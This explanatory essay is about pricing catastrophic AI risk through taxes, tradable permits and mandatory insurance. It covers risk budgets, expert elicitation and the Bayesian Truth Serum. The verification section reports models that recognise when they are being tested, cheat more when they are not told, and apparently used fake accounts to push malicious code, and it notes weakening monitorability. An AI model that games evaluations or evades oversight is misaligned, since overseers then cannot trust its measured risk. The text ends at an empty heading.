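# Taxes, tradable permits and mandatory insurance as ways to price catastrophic AI risk

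## What it means to put a price on catastrophic risk

Pricing catastrophic AI risk means making frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, pay in proportion to the chance that their systems cause a disaster. Such disasters include a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help and an AI system escaping human control. Economists have studied how to make polluters pay for the damage they do to other people for about a century, and the proposals for AI take most of their methods from that work.

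Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI experts was a 5% probability of an AI-caused extinction-level event, and a tenth of them put it at 25% or higher (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Any price on catastrophic risk depends heavily on which events it covers, and definitions of "catastrophe" differ greatly in scale. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The AI developer Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for much larger harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

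### Externalities and expected harm

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who have no say in it and get nothing for it. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou described the problem as a gap between two returns on an investment: the private net product, which goes to the investor, and the social net product, which counts everyone's gains and losses. Investors look only at the private return, so if bystanders cannot force a business to compensate them for harm, it does too much of the harmful activity. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024) give the standard example of a factory whose pollution makes the households downwind ill. Because the factory does not pay for their illness, it produces more than it would if it did.

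The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that frontier AI developers do not bear the risks that their systems create for everyone else. A polluting factory also imposes harm on others, but its smoke does damage every day, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. The quantity to price is therefore expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. In Weil's example, a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $2 billion.

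The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, set out what follows for safety spending. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The total cost to society is

*x + p(x)h*

and it is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. A company that must pay for all the harm faces the same sum, so it chooses the same level of care.

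If the company bears only a share *s* of the loss, it minimizes *x + s·p(x)h* and stops spending when another dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. At that point, another dollar would still prevent 1/*s* dollars of expected harm to society, or $20 if the company's share is 5%. In Weil's case, a safeguard that cost $200 million and halved the risk would be worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

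A developer's share of the harm from an AI catastrophe is small but not zero. In the textbook case, a factory owner can avoid the pollution by living upwind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race to build human-level AI, instead assumes that the disaster hits every competitor equally, as human extinction would. Still, the owners and staff of one company are a tiny fraction of the people who would lose, so their own stake covers very little of the total.

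Customers give developers another reason to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that can charge businesses more for safer AI, and finds that competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's safety spending. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, and the result may not carry over, because a business has much less reason to pay to avoid a stranger's losses than its own. Competition between developers, however, can reduce safety spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals.

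### The risk budget and per-firm quotas

A risk budget is the total probability of catastrophe from AI that a society decides to tolerate over a stated period. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call nearly the same thing "risk tolerance" and argue that regulators should set it through a democratic process. Their model is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. Early in 2025 they found that no AI developer had stated a comparable figure, and that each was setting its own tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chose. A later review of twelve developers' published safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found commitments too vague for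 outsiders to predict what a company would do. The policies' median score was about 18%.

A budget can conveniently be measured in risk units, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. Many regulators already use one in a million per year as the limit on a single person's risk of death from an activity, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). If the catastrophe is human extinction, one risk unit exposes every person alive to exactly that risk. Precedent is less useful for accidents that kill many people at once, because the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

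The most direct way to enforce a budget is to divide it into quotas, each of which caps the risk that one developer may create. Environmental regulators have long set similar limits on individual plants. But as EPA (2024) points out in its chapter on policy instruments, total pollution still depends on how many polluters there are. To stay within an AI risk budget, a regulator would have to shrink every existing quota whenever a new developer entered. Quotas also give a developer no reason to reduce risk below its limit, even where doing so would be cheap.

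### Charges, permits and liability

A risk charge is a tax or fee that a developer pays in proportion to the estimated catastrophic risk it creates. The government sets the price, and the total amount of risk depends on how developers respond. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes one version, in which developers pay a mandatory fee to a government indemnity program that would survey experts to estimate each developer's risk.

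A risk permit is a tradable right to create a stated amount of estimated risk. The government fixes the total by issuing a limited number of permits, and trading sets their price. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) sketches such a scheme for computing power, in which developers with weaker safeguards need more permits for the same training run.

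Under liability, a court sets the payment after the harm has occurred. A developer that looks ahead faces a price before then, equal to the damages it would owe multiplied by the probability of owing them. Compulsory insurance turns that expected cost into a premium, which the developer pays whether or not harm occurs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would impose minimum safety measures on the companies they cover.

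It matters whether a developer pays before or after a disaster. Shavell points out that liability works well only if the company has assets close in value to the harm it might cause, while a tax on expected harm does not require this. A developer worth $50 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but it can pay a yearly charge based on a small probability of one. Weil, however, argues that liability suits AI better than a tax does. The climate damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well understood, though nobody can trace a given flood to a given ton. Weil expects the reverse for AI, because the risk from any one decision in a lab is poorly understood, but investigators can probably trace any harm that occurs to a particular system.

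### Deterrence, compensation and revenue

Governments might make AI developers pay to change what developers do before a disaster, to support the victims afterwards, or to raise money. People often fail to distinguish these aims, but a scheme that achieves one can fail completely at another.

Deterrence depends on what the developer pays, so a charge deters equally well whether the treasury gives the proceeds to victims or spends them on roads. Compensation is also possible without deterrence. A fund that collected the same flat fee from every developer could pay victims generously, but no developer could lower its fee by becoming safer.

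Liability both compensates victims and encourages people to take care. Shavell observes that ordinary accident insurance also compensates victims, and at much lower cost, because the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. If compensation were the only goal, society would do better to abolish liability and rely on insurance, so the case for liability rests largely on the care it encourages. Weil makes the same distinction when criticizing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what US nuclear operators could owe and required them to insure up to the cap. Weil thinks that bargain makes sense only if one sees liability mainly as a way to compensate victims.

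Many proposals to tax AI are not meant to address catastrophic risk. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models because they expect automation to erode the income from existing taxes. A surcharge that depends only on usage falls equally on a safe model and a dangerous one. A policy can, however, both raise revenue and impose limits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan to cap the total production of robots and computing hardware, sell permits to the highest bidders and share the proceeds among all citizens. But a charge on risk raises less money the better it works, because developers avoid it by cutting the risk.

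### Why equal marginal costs are cheapest

Suppose two developers, A and B, each create 10 units of risk. Society limits their total risk to 10 units, a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe per year, so together they must cut 10 units. The marginal abatement cost, the cost of removing one more unit of risk, is $10 million times the number of units already cut for A and $40 million times that number for B. Both costs rise because each developer uses its cheapest safety measures first. Adding up the marginal costs, A pays a total of $5 million times the square of its cut, and B pays $20 million times the square of its own.

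Equal quotas would make each developer cut 5 units, at a total cost of $625 million. The table compares this with other ways of cutting the same 10 units.

| Units cut by A | Units cut by B | A's marginal cost ($m) | B's marginal cost ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 200 | 625 |
| 6 | 4 | 60 | 160 | 500 |
| 7 | 3 | 70 | 120 | 425 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | 40 | 425 |

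Under equal quotas, B pays for expensive safety measures while A leaves cheap ones unused. If A cuts a sixth unit for $55 million, B can skip its fifth and save $180 million. Total risk stays the same, and the total cost falls by $125 million. Such swaps save money until the two developers' marginal costs are equal, at $80 million each, with A cutting 8 units and B cutting 2.

A regulator could work out this division directly if it knew both developers' costs, but it usually does not. A price produces the same division without that knowledge. If the regulator charges $80 million per unit of risk, A cuts risk as long as cutting another unit costs less than $80 million, so it cuts 8 units. B cuts 2 for the same reason. Tradable permits also produce this division. If the regulator gives each developer five permits, A can sell three of them to B at $80 million each. A then spends $320 million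 on safety and earns $240 million, for a net cost of $80 million instead of the $125 million it would pay under quotas. B's cost falls from $500 million to $320 million.

The charge and the free permits produce the same level of safety, but under the charge the developers also pay the government $80 million for each of the 10 remaining units, or $800 million in all. That payment would leave both developers worse off than under quotas, even though the safety work itself costs less. They would have good reason to lobby for quotas or free permits unless the government returned the money.

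Real markets have achieved part of this saving. The United States began a trading program for sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, in 1995. According to estimates that EPA collected, compliance in the first phase cost 15 to 90% less than it would have under equally strict conventional rules, compared with a 36% saving in the example. But power companies traded less than economists had expected, and their marginal costs never fully equalized.

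A budget met at the lowest cost may still be set at the wrong level. An older edition of the guidelines, EPA (2017), distinguishes cost-effectiveness, which means meeting a given goal at the lowest cost, from efficiency, which also requires a well-chosen goal. The $80 million price in the example came from the budget and the developers' costs, without any estimate of damage. It would equal the expected harm of one risk unit only if a catastrophe cost $80 trillion. For Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm of one unit is $1 million, and a budget of 10 units would be much stricter than a comparison of costs and benefits could support. For a loss well above $80 trillion, the same budget would be too lax.

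The example also assumes that somebody can measure each developer's risk, and that the risks roughly add up. Adding probabilities this small is reasonable if the catastrophes are independent, because the chance of two in the same year is negligible. But one developer's choices can change another's risk. Anthropic once committed itself to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, which amounted to a voluntary quota. It gave up that approach in 2026, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others press on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. If so, A's cut of 8 units in the example might lower the total by much less than 8.

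That argument is convenient for a company loosening its own commitment, but Anthropic is not the only one to make it. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as stating that its safety framework would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations offered similar protection. A charge or a permit market partly addresses this concern, because every developer it covers faces the same price at the same time and none has to slow down alone. It does not constrain developers it doesn't cover, such as those in countries that do not take part.

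## Measuring the risk that a charge or permit would apply to

A tax office charging $80 million per risk unit, the price in the example above, would need to know how many units each developer created that year. A permit registry would need the same number to check that the developer held enough permits. No instrument measures this number, but a government could estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, infer it from tests and audits, or charge for a physical quantity that tends to rise with risk, such as the computing power used in training.

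| Base | How closely it tracks risk | How easily outsiders can verify it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability estimate | Aims at the right quantity, but experts disagree enormously | Catastrophes are too rare to check it against | Withhold evidence, influence the experts |
| Test and audit score | Reflects abilities and safeguards, but only those examined | Evaluators can repeat tests if they have access | Train models to do well on the tests |
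| Training compute | Loosely, and ignores safeguards | Easiest of the three | Use better algorithms, move work to stages that do not count |

### Computing power and test scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards, which is why *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it to decide which models need further scrutiny. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of the language model GPT-3 could barely add or multiply until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability. Their effect has been equivalent to doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer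 could reach the same capability three years later with a sixteenth of the compute. If the charge were proportional to compute, the developer would pay a sixteenth as much for a model that may be just as dangerous.

There is also no agreed way to count the computation used in training. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, but the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A charge on the narrower measure would encourage developers to shift work into the stages it left out.

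The more serious flaw is that compute doesn't measure how careful a developer is. Trout describes a precedent in US nuclear power, where the government charged operators for indemnity by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. A government could adjust a compute charge for the quality of each developer's safeguards, but it would then have to measure that quality.

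Tests and audits measure the risk more directly. Evaluators check whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network, and auditors inspect the defenses around the model. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to use scores from such tests and audits when setting premiums, because AI changes too fast for past losses to be a good guide. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of a single model at release. Periodic assessments would suit an annual charge.

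Someone still has to convert a test score into a probability. Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models do too well on them for the results to reveal much. The same commentary mentions that one of the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous uses had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. An outside auditor could easily have missed it too.

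### How experts estimate the probability of catastrophe

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for a probability and combining their answers. In careful versions, they answer separately, read one another's reasons and then revise. The wording of the question can greatly affect the answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability for extinction was 5%. The organizers asked other respondents about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

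An event tree breaks a catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps, with 2070 as the horizon:

- it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%)
- there are strong incentives to build them (80%)
- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do (40%)
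- some of the systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%)
- this grows until humanity has lost control permanently (40%)
- the loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%)

The product of the six figures is about 5%. Each step is easier to argue about than the total, but errors compound, so lowering all six figures by a third would bring the result below 0.5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

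Forecasting tournaments also draw on "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated for months, but neither group persuaded the other. At the end, the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%.

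Some individual estimates are much higher. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, on another occasion, an existential risk above 50%. The table converts several of these figures into risk units by spreading each probability evenly over its period, with the first three periods starting in 2022.

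| Estimate | Probability | Average risk units per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | about 50 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 3% by 2100 | about 390 |
| Carlsmith's event tree | 5% by 2070 | about 1,100 |
| Hinton's lower figure | 10% in 20 years | about 5,300 |

The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's event includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, and the danger probably varies from year to year. Still, the highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest, and even the lowest is five times the 10-unit budget in the earlier example.

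These are all estimates for AI as a whole, but a charge needs one for each developer. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) come closer to that in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, split each attack into steps, and asked experts how a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. They then used simulations to combine the answers into a range of estimates. A tax office would need this kind of conversion from test score to expected harm. Analysts can compare a cyberattack model with real losses because cyberattacks happen constantly, but they can't do that for extinction.

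### Why paying forecasters afterwards does not work

Organizers usually encourage honest forecasts with a scoring rule, which pays forecasters according to how closely their probabilities match what happens. Under the common Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a government multiplies the penalty by $1 million. One forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe this year at 1 in a million, and another puts it at 100 in a million. If no catastrophe happens that year, the second forecaster loses about one cent more than the first.

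A logarithmic rule more heavily penalizes anyone who gave a tiny probability to an event that then occurs. But the penalty is due only after the catastrophe, when the forecaster may be dead and the government may no longer exist. In every other year the lower forecast scores better, so a forecaster who expects no payments after a catastrophe does best by reporting a probability of zero. Waiting for a longer track record wouldn't help either, because if the true risk were 100 in a million per year, the average wait for one catastrophe would be 10,000 years.

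### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, needs no outcome at all. It pays experts by comparing their answers with one another, and Trout proposes using it to set AI developers' fees. A survey of 100 experts could work as follows:

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a certain model creates more than 10 risk units.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the group will answer yes.
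3. For each answer, the organizer divides the share of experts who gave it by the average prediction of that share (a geometric average) and takes the natural logarithm. This is the answer's information score, which is positive if the answer proved more common than the group predicted.
4. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so that experts take the second question seriously.

Suppose that 60 of the experts will have seen warning signs if the model is dangerous, but only 20 if it is safe. All of them know this and begin by considering the two cases equally likely. An expert who has seen a warning sign now thinks the model is 75% likely to be dangerous and predicts that 50% of the group will answer yes. An expert who has seen none puts the danger at 33% and predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the information scores are:

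| | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 60% | 20% |
| Average prediction of that share | 43% | 36% |
| Score for answering yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for answering no | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An expert who has seen a warning sign can expect 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about +0.11, from answering yes and about −0.19 from answering no. An expert who has seen none can expect +0.05 from honestly answering no and −0.28 from falsely answering yes. Honest answers do better in both cases because an expert's own evidence also affects how that expert expects others to answer. Someone who has seen a warning sign expects more yes answers than the group as a whole predicts, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common.

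Prelec's proof of the result assumes a large group whose members start from shared beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Trout adds that each respondent must expect a large majority of the others to be honest, and must have no other reason to lie. Developers do have another reason. At $10,000 per point, honesty is worth about $3,000 to the expert who has seen a warning sign. A developer whose false answer lowered its own assessment by one unit would save $80 million, so the payout would have to rise to about $260 million per point to outweigh that saving.

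Trout alternatively proposes ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer then gains nothing by understating its own risk, but it has a motive to exaggerate its rivals' risk. Trout would also make independent experts the vast majority of respondents. Participants would be barred from polling experts shortly before the survey, because the method works only if people predict others' answers from their own evidence.

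Collusion can make the method reward false answers. In the example, suppose the model is dangerous and 20 of the 60 experts who have seen warning signs agree to answer "no" without changing their predictions. The share answering "yes" falls to 40%, below the average prediction of 43%. An honest "yes" now scores −0.06 and a false "no" scores +0.07, and the survey wrongly indicates that most experts consider the model safe. Trout suggests heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. But frontier AI is a small field, and respondents could coordinate without leaving any evidence.

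Even when the method works, it reveals only what experts believe. If they all overlook the same source of risk, they will be paid for honest estimates that omit it.

### Attempts to verify risk in 2026

Developers do not yet assess risk in a form that a tax office could use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a chain of claims that various dangers are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and rates the overall risk in similar words. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring that risk.

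In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They also considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. A charge based on such methods might therefore not rise when the risk increased.

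The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in mid-October six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

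For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff saw extensive private evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This access did not produce a precise number, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A developer disputing a rival's tax bill, or a citizen who thought the bill too low, would have little evidence to use.

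Better access to documents doesn't solve the problem of test awareness. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Suspecting a test is harmless if the model would behave the same way without one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own audits linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. It adds that the company published almost nothing on how far this changed the model's behavior.

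A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task measured behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But if the result held more widely, a charge based on openly announced tests would understate Fable 5.2's risk by a factor of about five.

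A tax office would also have to determine why a score had improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being tested. Only better training should lower a developer's bill. But training a model to do well on tests may also teach it to recognize them, even if the developer doesn't intend this. Developers would have much more reason to train for the tests if the score determined a payment of billions of dollars.

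Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to be able to examine and alter a model's internal workings so that they can detect awareness the model does not express. But evaluators may have limited time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

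### What a hundredfold disagreement does to the incentive

Suppose one developer accounts for a tenth of the total risk. It would create about 5 units a year by the superforecasters' estimate and about 530 by Hinton's lower figure. At $80 million per unit, it would owe about $400 million a year under the first estimate and $42 billion under the second. A safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved its risk would save it $200 million a year in the first case and $21 billion in the second. Whether the developer buys the safeguard therefore depends on which estimate the tax office adopts.

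The developer can also save more by getting the estimate lowered than by reducing the risk. Halving the risk would halve its bill, while persuading the government to replace the high estimate with the low one, which is a hundred times lower, would cut it by 99%. Hiring experts to argue for the low estimate is probably also cheaper than safety research.

A charge based on the average of expert estimates can still depend mostly on one expert. If nine experts estimate the expected harm at 5 units and one estimates it at 530, the mean is 57.5 units and the median is 5. The mean is the right measure of expected harm if all ten are equally credible, but then one expert's estimate accounts for more than nine-tenths of the charge. Using the median limits that expert's influence, but it also disregards a warning that may be correct.

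Errors in the risk estimates do less damage when they affect every developer equally. If all the estimates were ten times too high, a permit market would still direct safety work to the developers who could do it most cheaply, although the cap would be stricter than the government intended. Errors that favor one developer over another shift some of that work to developers who must spend more to do it.

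As supporters of pricing can point out, every safety rule also rests on an estimate of risk, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator that requires a $100 million safeguard has implicitly judged the reduction in risk to be worth at least that much. But a rule often needs a much less precise estimate than a charge does. If the safeguard halves a developer's risk, and each unit of risk removed is worth $80 million, the rule makes sense for any developer that creates more than 2.5 units a year. Experts who estimate 5 units a year and experts who estimate 530 can therefore agree on the rule, even though the tax bills based on their estimates would differ about a hundredfold.

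The reply is stronger for expensive measures. A $10 billion safeguard that halved the risk would be worth requiring only if the risk exceeded 250 units, so the same experts would also disagree about whether to require it, and leaving the number unstated would only hide their disagreement.

Rules with a threshold can also make small measurement errors matter more. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. If a rule applied from a factor of 2, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would decide whether the company had any duty under it. The same difference would change a charge proportional to the factor by 1.5%.

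## How large a charge on extinction risk would be

Even if a government trusted its count of each developer's risk units, it would still have to decide how much to charge per unit. By Pigou's reasoning, the charge would equal the expected harm of one unit, but the $80 million in the two-developer example was not based on harm. To put a figure on human extinction, economists usually start with what people pay to protect their own lives.

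### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the sum regulators use to value small reductions in the risk of death. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay for safety, or by measuring the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Together they give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

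One risk unit, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year, means 340 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. At $10 million per death, the charge is $3.4 billion per unit, or $10 for every American. The $10 million value is low by the standards of current policy. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has raised its value from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. At the 2025 value, the charge would be $4.8 billion per unit.

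Extinction would also kill everyone outside the United States, so one risk unit means about 8,200 expected deaths worldwide, or $82 billion at the American value. Economists usually assign a lower value to the lives of poorer people, because they can pay less for safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a formula for how the value of a year of life rises with consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 44% of the American figure. If each doubling adds less well-being than the one before, as many economists assume, the share is only 21%.

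A simpler adjustment makes the value of a life proportional to income. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide charge would be about four times the American one, or $13.6 billion per unit. Many people dislike valuing lives by income, but for extinction risk doing so affects only the size of the charge, because a developer cannot shift the risk from rich people to poor ones.

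By any of these measures, $80 million per unit is very low. It values an American life at about $235,000 if only Americans count, and a human life at less than $10,000 if everyone counts equally. The most expensive unit of risk in the example cost $400 million to remove, so a charge of $3.4 billion would lead both developers to remove all their risk. The budget of 10 units was therefore far looser than that charge would justify. Real developers would probably find the last units much more expensive to remove, and might be able to remove them only by not building the model.

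### Where the value stops applying

Multiplying a $10 million value of a statistical life by 340 million people gives a total loss of $3.4 quadrillion, almost 120 times annual US output. Nobody could pay that. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, so it does not imply that anyone would pay such a sum. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death might pay close to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, though that is more than a year's output per American. But they can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death unless they have that much. Willingness to pay therefore rises more slowly than the risk once the sums become large relative to a person's wealth.

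People who had already given up most of their income for safety would value one more risk unit at much less than $10. This has little effect on the charge for a single unit, which costs each American $10 a year, or for a budget of 10 units, which costs $100, but it matters a great deal at the upper end of the expert estimates. At 5,300 units a year, the level implied by Hinton's lower figure, the charge would be $53,000 per person, nearly all of what an average American consumes.

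The usual value may also be too low. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects their family and country to survive. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an argument that evolution should have made people more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. But wage studies can't measure how much more people would pay to avoid dying along with everyone they know. None of this addresses Weitzman's "dismal theorem", under which the expected loss may have no upper bound.

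### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers spending to reduce the risk, which is a different question from how much to charge for it. He begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity. Many experts consider the risk from AI over the next decade at least as large. Jones acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

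The value of a statistical life leads to a similar conclusion. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values life at $10 million, which is more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Because the payment protects decades of remaining life, people could spread it over 10 or 20 years, at 5–10% of income a year. How much of this society should spend depends on how well the spending reduces the risk.

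Jones's model has one representative person who divides income between consumption and safety. Its baseline assumptions are:

- a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years
- no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk
- spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable part
- the remaining life of an average American is worth 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after allowing for ten years of aging and a 1% discount rate
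- future generations count for nothing

If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v*

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Solving the full model gives a much higher figure, 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5%, if one future generation counts. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best amount to spend was zero, usually because the risk was low and safety spending did little to reduce it.

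These percentages look too high for the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values removing the whole 1% at about 1.2 years of GDP, so removing a third of it is worth only about 0.4 years. The March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of the consumption people give up. If the cost covers all ten years, safety spending is not worthwhile at a 1% risk. It becomes worthwhile above about 2.4%, and at a 5% risk the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion that society should spend heavily could still be right, but only if the risk is higher or safety measures are more effective than the baseline assumes.

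### Why the tax rate is a different number

The charge depends only on the harm, whereas optimal spending also depends on what safety measures cost. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, on safety would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Even the cheapest one-in-a-million reduction would cost about $8 billion, so a developer facing a charge of $3.4 billion for that much risk would not buy it. The government should still levy the charge, because each one-in-a-million chance of extinction does that much expected harm and the developer could avoid paying by building a less dangerous system.

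Even if society could remove nearly all the risk for very little money, the correct charge would still be $3.4 billion per unit. The revenue is also not a guide to how much to spend on safety. A 1% risk spread over ten years is 1,000 units a year, so the charge would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about 12% of GDP, even if no safety measure were worth buying. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the proceeds on safety research, but the model does not provide a rate for such a tax.

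### A case that ignores future generations

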